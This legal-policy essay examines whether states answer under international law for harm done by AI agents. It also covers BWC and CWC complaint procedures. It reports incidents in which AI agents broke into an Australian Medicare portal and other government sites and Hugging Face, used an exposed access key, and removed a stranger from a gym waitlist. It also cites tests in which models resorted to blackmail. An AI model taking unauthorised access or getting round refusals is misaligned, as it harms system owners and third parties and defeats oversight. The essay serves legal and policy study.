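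The opposing argument relies on what American authorities know and can do. California's own expert group found that evidence of AI models adding to chemical and biological weapons risks for novices "has grown", according to a State Senate press release. In its climate opinion, the ICJ expects more of capable states, and few governments have better access to AI expertise or to the companies. Yet the federal framework is voluntary, the state laws let companies set the standard, and no public body has to examine a biological design tool before its release. Gaps in federal DNA screening requirements make this worse, since a privately funded customer may be able to order from a supplier that does not screen.

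The second argument is the stronger one under the broad reading of Article IV, although it does not show that the United States needs a licensing system. It is most persuasive on the narrower point that a state aware of a serious risk should have an office with the duty to investigate the models concerned, including specialised ones, and the power to require safeguards if the results are bad. The United States has parts of this in several places, but no single office has both the duty and the power. The Senate's proposed power to block unsafe models would supply one of the missing parts if it also covered small biological and chemical models.

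## The Medicare breach: whether a private AI agent's conduct is the state's

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An AI agent is a system that takes actions on computers or in the world with little human direction. The breach is a well-documented example of a private agent doing wrong across a border, though it had nothing to do with weapons and seems to have done little damage. If the law treated the agent's conduct as that of the United States, where OpenAI is based, the same would be true of an agent that helped somebody obtain a pathogen.

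### What the agent did

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. In OpenAI's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". It found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. There it ran commands, read source code and internal files, and wrote files to the server.

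The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, dates it to about 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information.

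OpenAI's agents had also used the sites of three other Australian bodies. They found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to query a reporting system. They obtained internal settings and logs from a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. They also tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

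In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. The company's later statement, as Gibson quotes it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Australia had its own forensic investigation by then, but it had not known of the breach until it heard from OpenAI.

### How Australia and OpenAI responded

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". The government set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response to it (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). The company said it had delayed because it wanted time to investigate and give a full account (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government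 websites without authorization*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but did not release the findings. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), by the AI incident-tracking website Bot Mutiny, reports that the recommendations include considering compulsory incident reports with deadlines, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator would enforce safety standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia.

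ABC News reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. One likely difficulty is that computer crimes usually require a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and OpenAI's account suggests that nobody there knew of it at the time. A "failure to prevent" offence could avoid this problem. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, which makes a company liable for bribes its associates pay unless it had adequate procedures to stop them.

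Albanese's announcement was directed at the company and included no claim against the United States. This fits the rules of attribution, but it is weak evidence of his government's legal view, because a government may have political reasons for not accusing an ally.

### State organs and delegated powers

Under the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct attributable to it only if the conduct also breaches an international obligation. Even if American officials had carried out the Medicare breach themselves, Australia might have had trouble showing that the United States had breached an obligation, because governments disagree about whether a remote intrusion that causes no damage violates another state's sovereignty.

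OpenAI is a private company, not a state organ such as a ministry or an army, so Article 4 does not attribute its conduct to the United States. The ICJ has accepted that a group can be an organ in fact if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument, but a developer with private investors and paying customers falls far short of that test. State ownership alone would not make it an organ either, because the Commission's commentary treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless another rule of attribution applies.

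Under Article 5, a state is responsible for a private body's conduct when the body is using public powers granted by the state's law. The commentary's examples include private guards who run a prison and airlines that carry out immigration checks. OpenAI was training a model to look up statistics, which any company may do without public authority.

### How much control is enough

Article 8 covers "a person or group of persons" acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on control is the ICJ's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped select their targets. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels, but not for their crimes against civilians. Attributing those crimes to the United States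 would have required proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them.

In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes in the Bosnian war. It held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. A state has this if it finances or equips the group and also helps plan its general military activity, even if it gives no orders about particular crimes. The ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility in its 2007 Srebrenica judgment. It said that overall control stretched the link between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility almost to breaking point. It required the state to have given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred.

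Under either test, the Medicare breach does not appear to be attributable to the United States. OpenAI set the task as part of its own training programme, and nothing in its account suggests that the American government planned or directed the run. The tribunal in *Tadić* also limited its looser test to organised groups, and required specific instructions or later public approval from the state for the acts of private individuals.

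The two tests could lead to different results if a government funded a national AI project and helped plan the research, but left a company to run the experiments. Under the overall control test, if it applied to companies, the state might be responsible for anything an agent did abroad during the project. Under the effective control test, the state would be responsible only if it had controlled the particular training run. Effective control is the safer statement of current law, because the ICJ has applied it in two major cases and considers that Article 8 reflects customary law.

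Regulating a company is not the same as controlling it under either test. A government that examines a model or requires safeguards supervises the developer's work, but the developer still decides what work to do. A rule that attributed every regulated company's conduct to the state would give governments a reason not to oversee developers.

Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. In the Tehran embassy case, the ICJ did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then approved the occupation and ordered that it continue, and the Court held Iran responsible for the militants' conduct from that point on. Mere approval is not enough, so an American official who defended OpenAI, or a prosecutor who declined to charge it, would not make the breach an act of the United States. OpenAI's apology would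 not either, because a company cannot adopt conduct on a state's behalf.

### Whether an AI agent is a person or a tool

The analysis so far has treated OpenAI as the "person" under Article 8. It would be hard to argue that the agent itself was the person, even though it chose how to get into the portal and no employee told it to. An AI agent is not a person under American or Australian law, and nothing in the Articles suggests that software could be one. Under the Commission's commentary, a "group of persons" need not have legal personality, but the Commission meant groups such as loosely organised rebels, who are still people.

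It is more accurate to treat the agent as its operator's tool and ask whether the company's conduct in running it is attributable to the state. Governments have taken this approach to machines elsewhere. In 2019, the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons endorsed principles on autonomous weapons, including that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The explanatory note to a 2005 UN convention on electronic contracts states that the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed is responsible for the messages it generates.

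State responsibility does not generally depend on intention. If an army's automatic air-defence system shot down an airliner by mistake, the state would still be responsible, even though no officer had chosen the target. The same reasoning answers the main objection to calling OpenAI's model a tool, which is that ordinary tools do not choose their own methods. The word "tool" does make the breach sound more deliberate than it was, since OpenAI did not intend its model to break in.

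Treating agents as persons would also weaken the law where it is most needed. A government that ran its own agent could claim that the agent had disobeyed, much as it might blame a contractor. It could then reduce its responsibility by choosing a more autonomous system.

The tool approach is hard to apply to rules that depend on purpose, such as the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon. If a state's AI agent bought a toxic chemical for a harmful plan that no official wanted, it would be hard to show that the state intended to have a chemical weapon. The BWC would be easier to apply, because Article I depends on whether the type and quantity of a biological agent have a peaceful justification.

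### Government contracts and state-run agents

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Contracts like these do not make everything a company does the conduct of the state, since even arming and financing the contras did not make everything they did the conduct of the United States. Whether a company's conduct is the state's depends on what the government asked the company to do and who was in charge.

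| Arrangement | Is an agent's unlawful act abroad the state's own? |
|---|---|
| A ministry buys the company's products, and a separate company experiment goes wrong | No |
| A government pays for research and leaves the company to run it | Not unless the government controlled the particular run |
| A government tells the company to break into a foreign system | Yes, under Article 8 |
| A law gives the company a public power, such as deciding visa applications, and its agent exceeds that power | Yes, under Articles 5 and 7 |
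| Officials run the agent themselves | Yes, under Articles 4 and 7 |

The table leaves out the situation closest to the Medicare breach, in which a government gives lawful instructions and the agent goes beyond them. Suppose a health ministry had hired OpenAI to collect published statistics from other countries, and the agent had broken into the portal to get them. The Commission's commentary says that a state that gives lawful instructions to a private person does not generally bear the risk that the person will carry them out unlawfully. It suggests asking whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

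The agent broke in to find the figure it had been told to find, so the intrusion looks incidental to the mission. The ministry could answer that a contract for published figures plainly excluded break-ins, which would be a good answer if the company ran the agent alone. But if the ministry had effective control of the operation, the law would attribute the intrusion to the state even if the agent had ignored particular instructions.

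If officials run the agent, Article 7 removes most of this argument. It attributes the conduct of state organs and of bodies with public powers to the state, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government could still try to excuse the breach as force majeure, which Article 23 defines as an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes compliance materially impossible. A state cannot use this excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that gave an agent live internet access, knowing that similar agents had broken into other people's systems, would find the excuse very hard to use.

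### Whether a state could have foreseen the conduct

When a company acts on its own account, the remaining question is whether the state failed in its own duty of care. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development and use of AI agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers harm from malfunction as well as misuse, and protects companies and individuals abroad as well as foreign governments. The qualifier "arguably" is warranted because it is disputed whether any general duty of due diligence exists.

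The same article identifies a difficulty. States usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and an agent may behave in ways that nobody predicted.

This would have been a fairly good defence for the United States in June 2026. ABC News describes the Australian breach as the first of its kind. Just Security had already warned of cross-border risks from agents and pointed to Anthropic's report that models in its tests had resorted to blackmail and leaks. But these warnings described a general tendency, and it would be harsh to say they obliged a government to supervise one company's training runs. With so little harm done, a claim that the United States breached a duty of care in June would probably fail.

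The defence became much weaker over the following weeks. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models, and Anthropic revealed that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued a public notice about the Hugging Face breach on 24 July. On 11 August it issued another notice (Australian Signals Directorate 2026), which described an AI assistant that had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class, and warned that agents may find loopholes in their instructions. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed that summer to breach the US Department of Education's website.

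A government with a frontier developer on its territory can therefore no longer claim that such an intrusion is unforeseeable. An intrusion can be foreseeable even if the government could not have predicted the particular website or method. The Srebrenica judgment likewise required only awareness of a serious risk.

The Medicare breach alone does not prove that a state should foresee an agent helping someone obtain a pathogen, because getting past a website's controls requires different abilities. But it shows that an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around, which matters for any safeguard that relies on the agent to stop when told to. If the developer also rates the model as potentially dangerous in biology, a government has evidence of both the ability to cause harm and the tendency to get around refusals. That evidence is enough to require the government to investigate,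 but not to assume that every agent is dangerous.

Practical precautions were also available. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI blocked live internet access in these research environments and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. It said its current monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff. A state could require such measures of every developer at modest cost. A state that knew of the danger and required nothing would have difficulty showing that it had made a reasonable effort. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that a system should not be responsible for containing itself. Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but the principle is sound and also applies to governments that leave all the checking to developers.

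OpenAI delayed telling Australia about the breach. If American officials had learned of it in August, the duty to warn in *Corfu Channel* would have given them good reason to alert Australia at once, but nothing in the Australian or company accounts suggests that they knew. Under American incident-reporting laws, reports go to American offices, so a foreign victim depends on those offices or the company to pass on a warning.

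### An agent that works across three countries

Suppose a company headquartered in Country A trains an AI agent there and runs it in a data centre in Country B. A customer in Country C is planning an attack and asks the agent for help. The agent gets past a supplier's checks and orders a dangerous pathogen, which the supplier delivers to the customer. All three countries are parties to the BWC, and no government knew of the plan.

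The acquisition is not the act of any of the three states. None of their organs took part, the company had no public powers, and no government instructed it or controlled the operation. None of the states has adopted the conduct since. If the customer had been an officer in Country C's army acting in that capacity, Article 4 would apply and Country C would itself have breached Article I of the BWC. If Country A's government had told the company to serve the customer, the company's help would be Country A's act under Article 8.

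Otherwise each state is responsible only for its own failure to prevent the acquisition. BWC Article IV depends on territory, jurisdiction or control, so the three countries are in different positions.

| Country | Link to the acquisition | Does Article IV apply? | What the country could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the customer's | The customer receives the pathogen on its territory | Yes | Enforced its criminal law and controlled access to pathogens |
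| B, the host | The agent places the order from computers on its territory | Probably, if ordering is part of acquiring | Acted on warnings and made the data centre identify its clients |
| A, the developer's | It has legal authority over the company, which operates the agent remotely | Disputed | Tested the agent and required safeguards before and after release |

Country C has the clearest duty, but if it is a low-income country, it might have had little chance of detecting the order. Country B can point out that a data centre handles a vast number of tasks and that its operator often cannot see what clients are doing. Until someone warns Country B, due diligence probably requires it only to know who operates large AI systems on its territory and to have the power to shut one down.

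Country A could do the most, but it also has the strongest argument that it has no duty to act. The customer, the supplier and the pathogen are all abroad, so it can argue that the acquisition took place outside its territory, jurisdiction and control. A company's control of a server is also not control by the state. But Country A has authority over the company and can order it to switch the agent off, wherever the computers are. States already use this kind of authority. For example, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control even if they store it in another country.

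The argument for applying Article IV to Country A is stronger with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot gives information to a customer, who then does the acquiring. Here, a system the company operates did part of the acquiring itself by placing the order. If the company is under Country A's jurisdiction, then arguably so is what it does through its agent. No court has considered this reading, and Country A would reply that Article IV regulates the place where someone acquires a weapon. The text permits either reading, but Country A's would let the state with the most influence over the agent avoid the duty altogether.

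Country A has other duties that do not depend on this point. Resolution 1540 requires it to outlaw assisting such a plot. The relevant paragraph does not limit the ban to plots at home, although it may not cover careless help. If the customer had wanted a chemical weapon, CWC Article VII would have required Country A to forbid companies on its territory to assist anyone with it, wherever that person was. Country A may also have a general duty not to let people use its territory to harm other states, though its existence and scope are less certain.

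Suppose the company had learned a month earlier that the agent was getting past suppliers' checks, and had reported this to Country A. Country A could no longer say that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. Its failure to ask for a fix or to warn the other countries would be hard to defend under the general duty, and under Article IV, if it applies. If Country A had passed the warning to Country B and Country B had ignored it, Country B's inaction would be similarly hard to defend.

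More than one of the states may be in breach, and none can excuse itself by pointing to another's failure. If the company had published the agent's weights instead, the customer could have run the agent at home, and Country B would not have been involved. Country A's last chance to act would have been before publication.

### The argument that nobody answers

Just Security concludes that international accountability for the harm AI agents do "is not a given". Agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state, their behaviour may be unforeseeable, and companies' commitments to respect human rights are voluntary at the international level. Even when a state is responsible, no central authority enforces international law. An agent might therefore do serious harm in another country without any state being held accountable.

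Part of this concern applies to all private wrongdoing. International law did not attribute the Trail smelter's pollution to Canada either, yet Canada had to pay because it was responsible for preventing such harm. The foreseeability point has also weakened since Just Security described agents as "just beginning to emerge". Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, which increases the care that the law can require.

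Domestic law can fill more of the gap. Australia can regulate any company that wants to operate there, and its proposed standards would apply to foreign developers whether or not their home governments had been careless. This works well against a company that values the Australian market, but much less well against a small developer with no assets or customers there. A fine imposed after an epidemic would also not compensate many victims.

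A gap in liability would remain if a state took every reasonable precaution and an agent still did harm. The seabed mining opinion accepted the same gap for sponsored companies. States could close it by treaty, as they did for space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for private space activities as well as their own. A 1972 convention makes the launching state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million.

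Space law is an imperfect model, because governments carried out nearly all launches when they accepted those rules, and a launch is easier to trace to one country than an AI agent is. Governments would also be reluctant to accept responsibility for every mistake by a private AI company. A narrower rule for agents that contribute to biological or chemical attacks would be more realistic, but neither weapons treaty contains one.

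## Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022: raising a complaint against another state

No prosecutor enforces the BWC, so a government that thinks another state has neglected its duties must raise the matter itself. It can consult the other parties under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Cuba used Article V to call a formal meeting of the parties in 1997, when it accused the United States of releasing a crop pest. Russia did the same in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military work in Ukrainian laboratories, and it then made the first complaint under Article VI. Russia's case is the closest precedent for a complaint about AI companies because Russia argued, in part, that the United States had breached Article IV by failing to control private contractors.

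### What Articles V and VI allow

Under Article V, the parties agree to consult and cooperate "in solving any problems which may arise" in applying the treaty. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) stresses the breadth of this provision, which lets a state raise a problem concerning any article, or even the preamble, without alleging a breach.

Under the narrower Article VI, a state may complain to the Security Council if it finds another party "acting in breach" of its obligations. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. According to *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), a thesis prepared with the BWC's support unit, a disagreement about interpretation alone is not grounds for a complaint.

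Article V does not mention formal meetings, so the parties developed the procedure at their Review Conferences. In 1980 they agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all. In 1986 they added that such a meeting could consider any problem and that states would cooperate in clarifying it. They also agreed that a party could ask for specialised help. UNIDIR notes that this option carries no risk of a Security Council veto.

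A state sends its request for a meeting to the treaty's depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under deadlines the parties set in 1991, the depositaries must hold an informal meeting within 30 days of the request and the formal meeting within 60 days. The states that attend share the cost.

Zanders points out in *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022) that the duty to answer a request for clarification comes from these conferences, since the treaty does not contain the word "clarification". The parties have reaffirmed the duty by consensus many times, most recently in 2016, though a government could argue that it is only political.

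Neither article creates a body that can check whether an answer is true. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States consulted Moscow, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

The Security Council has never promised to act on complaints either. After the BWC opened for signature in 1972, Poland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia proposed a resolution declaring the Council ready to consider complaints immediately. They withdrew it because China threatened a veto.

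### Cuba's complaint about an insect

On 21 October 1996 an American government aircraft crossed Cuba, with permission, on its way to spray drug crops in Colombia. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. Cuba suspected that the aircraft had released the insects and sent a note to American diplomats in Havana on 26 December. In February 1997 the United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below and released smoke to mark the American aircraft's position. It said the spray tank had held extra fuel for the long flight.

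Cuba then wrote to the UN Secretary-General, asked the UN's food agency for help against the insects and raised the matter in the UN Disarmament Commission. The US State Department dismissed the accusation in May as "deliberate disinformation". Cuba's *Lettre datée du 26 juin 1997, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1997) forwarded a technical report responding to the American account of the flight. On 30 June Cuba asked Russia to arrange a formal consultative meeting, which opened in Geneva on 25 August, just inside the 60-day limit.

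Each side had 30 minutes to make its case and could then add to it. According to a news report archived by FAS, an American scientists' association, the chairman, British ambassador Ian Soutar, said afterwards that the flight and the infestation were both clear but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate. The United States objected that it had already answered the allegations, and the meeting took no action on Cuba's request.

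The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records a disagreement about what Article V of the BWC requires. Some states thought the meeting had left matters unresolved, while others thought holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. As a compromise, the parties could send written observations until 27 September. About a dozen did. Several saw no proof or no causal link, and others remained unconvinced or could not draw a conclusion in the time available. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all parties that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed.

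Cuba had shown that the infestation followed the flight, but not that the flight caused it, since an insect can also arrive with imported plants. Zanders notes that Cuba did not press the United States to prove that the aircraft's equipment could not release insects, and that the United States did not ask for an independent genetic analysis of the insects' origin, although these tests might have helped.

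Zanders nevertheless thinks the meeting managed the conflict successfully, because both countries let the matter rest. The meeting also set a precedent on scope. Some governments, including the United States, doubted that the BWC covered insects but agreed to hear Cuba without settling the question. A state that wanted to discuss AI could cite this precedent if others objected that the treaty does not cover software.

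### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia had long accused the United States of illegal biological work in former Soviet countries. After invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it took its claims about Ukrainian laboratories to the Security Council in March and May. UN disarmament officials replied that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. On 13 June Russia sent questions to the United States. It considered the reply inadequate and on 29 June requested a formal consultative meeting.

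The parties met in private from 5 to 9 September. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, identifies four subjects that Russia raised:

- an American patent that Russia claimed had uses in biological warfare;
- collections of pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories, which Russia said had little to do with the main local diseases;
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
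- money that Ukraine received from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

The United States and Ukraine denied any weapons work and answered the claims in detail. The United States said that the programme protected public health and reduced biological threats, and that Russia had taken part in such cooperation for almost two decades. According to Zanders, many of the documents Russia described as secret had been on public websites for years.

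One of Russia's papers, *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022), alleged that private American defence contractors, including Black & Veatch and Metabiota, had helped to plan and run suspect projects, and that the United States had therefore failed to take the measures Article IV requires. It cited a 2005 agreement that allowed the United States to request samples of dangerous pathogens and to restrict access to results. It also quoted a 2015 memo in which a regional office of Ukraine's security service expressed concern about foreign influence over laboratories.

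Even if these documents are genuine, they show only that contractors worked with dangerous pathogens and that some of the work was confidential. Research on disease surveillance or vaccines fits the same description. Russia's Article IV claim depended on its claim about weapons, because the United States had nothing to prevent if the work was peaceful. Russia also had to show that the work was under American jurisdiction or control, since the laboratories were in Ukraine.

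Reactions varied widely among the 89 parties that attended and Syria, which had signed but not ratified the treaty. Lentzos sorted them using public statements. The table leaves out the United States and Ukraine.

| Position | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported the consultation and thought questions remained, without alleging a breach | 8, including China, Cuba and Iran |
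| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and the procedure without taking sides | 12 |
| Took no public position | 25 |

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records no consensus on the outcome. Governments published more than 70 working papers, making the meeting more open in that respect than Cuba's 1997 consultation. The parties released very few details of the 1997 consultation, according to Think Global Health.

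### The vote in the Security Council

Russia lodged its complaint under Article VI on 24 October 2022. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) describes the accompanying draft resolution, which proposed a commission to investigate and report by 30 November. All 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States, would have sat on the commission. Lentzos found that Russia's 310-page dossier contained the same information Russia had presented in Geneva.

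The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no member had a veto.

The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), the official record of the meeting, includes the members' explanations of their votes. China said that Russia's questions had not received full answers and that an investigation was a legitimate next step. Russia accused Western governments of replacing the Council's judgement with their own "biased national assessments".

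Most of the others objected to the evidence. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning enough evidence to justify an inquiry even before the accused state responds. Norway had studied the documents and concluded that they pointed to peaceful cooperation. Mexico was willing in principle to have the Council consider a complaint under Article VI, but found no credible evidence in this one.

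Some Council members also criticized the proposed procedure. Mexico argued that nobody could set up a commission, investigate and report within 28 days, and that Russia should not judge its own complaint. Norway objected that Russia had drafted the resolution itself. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI before the Council set a precedent.

No independent body inspected the laboratories in response to the complaint, so the vote did not formally clear the United States and Ukraine. But Russia's evidence did not establish a weapons programme, and no other state alleged a breach. Council members wanted credible evidence before they would agree to an investigation, but a state with an honest complaint may need an investigation to obtain that evidence.

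### A complaint about AI regulation under the BWC

Suppose a government's experts buy access to a foreign company's AI model and find that it gives serious help to people trying to make a biological weapon. The government also learns that no official in the company's home country has the power to demand better safeguards. Both countries are parties to the BWC, and nobody has yet used the model to make a weapon.

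This complaint clearly falls within Article V, because whether Article IV requires rules for AI developers is a problem in applying the treaty. The complaining government does not have to suffer harm or prove a breach first. It could ask which agency examines AI models for biological risks, whether that agency can obtain test results from companies, and what the agency can do if the results are bad. A government could give good answers in a few pages, and would have difficulty hiding the lack of them.

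The host country might offer more than written answers. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to examine a laboratory where Russia had alleged illegal work. Russia declined to join, saying that such visits have no formal status under the BWC. A country could similarly let foreign experts observe how its officials test AI models. The visit would prove little about models the experts did not see, but it would show whether the testing body existed and was competent.

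A formal meeting could discuss the complaint but might reach no conclusion, and the 1997 and 2022 meetings both failed to agree on the substance. Zanders notes that the rules used in 2022 allow a vote by special majority if efforts at consensus fail, so the accused state cannot formally block a decision. Governments that value consensus would be reluctant to hold such a vote, and the result would not oblige the accused state to change its laws.

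Article VI can also cover a failure to regulate, because it refers to any breach of "obligations deriving from the provisions of the Convention" and the duty to take necessary measures is one of these. The accused state could object that there is no breach until somebody obtains a weapon, and the law on this is still unsettled. It could also object that the complaint is a dispute about interpretation, because the parties have never agreed that "necessary measures" include rules for AI developers.

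The argument about interpretation should not be enough to exclude the complaint. Almost every allegation of a breach requires some interpretation, and Article VI would be useless if an accused state could escape it by disputing a word. The objection is a stronger reason to start with Article V, which covers both kinds of disagreement, than to reject the complaint. Consulting first would also let the accused state correct a factual mistake.

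### Evidence without inspectors

A state can prove a gap in regulation more easily than a secret weapons programme. Laws are normally public, and so are many companies' safety reports and risk ratings. A foreign government can buy access to a publicly sold model and test it, whereas Russia could not send its scientists into an American-funded laboratory. A government's submission to the BWC's annual exchange of information on legislation would also be strong evidence of what it has or has not enacted.

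The complainant would still need to prove more than the absence of a dedicated AI statute, because the accused state might supervise developers under an export law, a public health law or a general power to protect national security. The accused state might also have confidential test results showing that the safeguards work. If it refused to describe those results even in confidence, other governments could reasonably give little weight to its claim that the safeguards work, although the refusal alone would not prove a breach.

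Publishing a model's answers from test results could help an attacker. The complainant could instead publish its testing method and scores in general terms and show the sensitive answers only to a small group of experts. A private consultative meeting suits this better than an open Security Council debate. The experts should come from several countries, because a government with a competing AI industry has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a foreign model.

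Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, because a company can change a model's safeguards overnight. States meeting 60 days later might be examining a different product. The complainant should record the model's version, the date and the exact test, and ask the company to preserve its own records. Without these precautions, the delay could leave an AI complaint as inconclusive as Cuba's.

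The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged uses of biological and chemical weapons under a separate mechanism, without the Security Council's consent. This mechanism would help after an attack, but it does not cover a complaint that a country has inadequate laws. Zanders notes that it did not cover the laboratory work in Ukraine either.

### What the veto does

The United States and China host many of the leading AI developers, and both are permanent members of the Security Council. Either can veto an investigation of itself or of an ally, even if the other 14 members support it. An Article VI complaint is therefore very unlikely to lead to an investigation of either country.

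Article 27(3) of the UN Charter provides a partial safeguard by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council takes certain decisions about settling it peacefully. A complainant could argue that this covers an investigation under Article VI, so the accused state must abstain. But permanent members have largely ignored the rule for decades, and they can avoid it by describing a matter as a "situation" instead of a dispute. Both Russia and the United States voted on Russia's draft in 2022. The rule also would not stop an ally of the accused state from vetoing an investigation.

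A complaint against a country without a veto or a close ally on the Council has a better chance. It still needs nine votes, and members may hesitate to treat a missing AI law as a matter of international peace and security. They would have more reason to act if the state had ignored a specific warning about a dangerous model.

The reactions in 2022 suggest that a complainant should let a neutral state draft the resolution and propose independent investigators with a realistic deadline. A permanent member could still veto the resolution, but would find it harder to justify doing so. These steps would also help distinguish a serious complaint from propaganda. Lentzos warns that nothing stops Russia from requesting more meetings to support its claims, and any government could misuse a complaint about AI in the same way.

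### The Navalny questions and the CWC's deadlines

The CWC has a stronger procedure in Article IX, which a state could use to complain about an AI tool for designing poisons. The article covers "any matter which may cause doubt about compliance", so a party could ask how another state ensures under Article VI(2) that private companies use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. The CWC and its Verification Annex set much shorter deadlines than the BWC's Review Conferences did.

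| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A state answers another state's request for clarification | 10 days |
| The OPCW's Executive Council forwards a request that comes through it | 24 hours |
| The state answers the Executive Council | 10 days |
| If doubts remain, the requesting state may seek a special session of all the parties | From 60 days after its request to the Council, or sooner if urgent |
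| The Executive Council may stop a challenge inspection | 12 hours |
| Inspectors get inside the site's perimeter | 108 hours after they arrive in the country |

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020 and was later treated in Germany. That October the OPCW confirmed that samples contained a nerve agent related to the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed. On 5 October 2021 the United Kingdom, on behalf of 45 states, formally asked Russia to explain the poisoning within the 10-day limit.

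Russia replied within days, as the deadline required. It denied responsibility and questioned the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Sweden in turn. The states that had asked did not consider the reply an adequate explanation, and what had happened remained unsettled. Under Article IX(2), an answer must contain enough information to resolve the doubt, but no neutral body automatically decides whether it does.

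The questions are still a useful precedent for cases about private conduct. A state has duties under the CWC when anyone uses a chemical weapon on its territory, even if its officials were not involved. Other parties can therefore ask what it did to prevent and investigate the attack without first proving who carried it out. They could similarly ask a country that hosts AI developers how it supervises them. If it answered that it had never considered the risk, this would be useful evidence that it had not exercised due diligence.

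### What inspectors could learn at a software company

If questions don't resolve the concern, a party can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another party's territory, or in any other place under that party's jurisdiction or control. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and no country has a veto. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote against it on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the CWC.

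No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that an inspection that finds nothing could appear to clear a guilty state. A government may also fear that its rival will request one in return.
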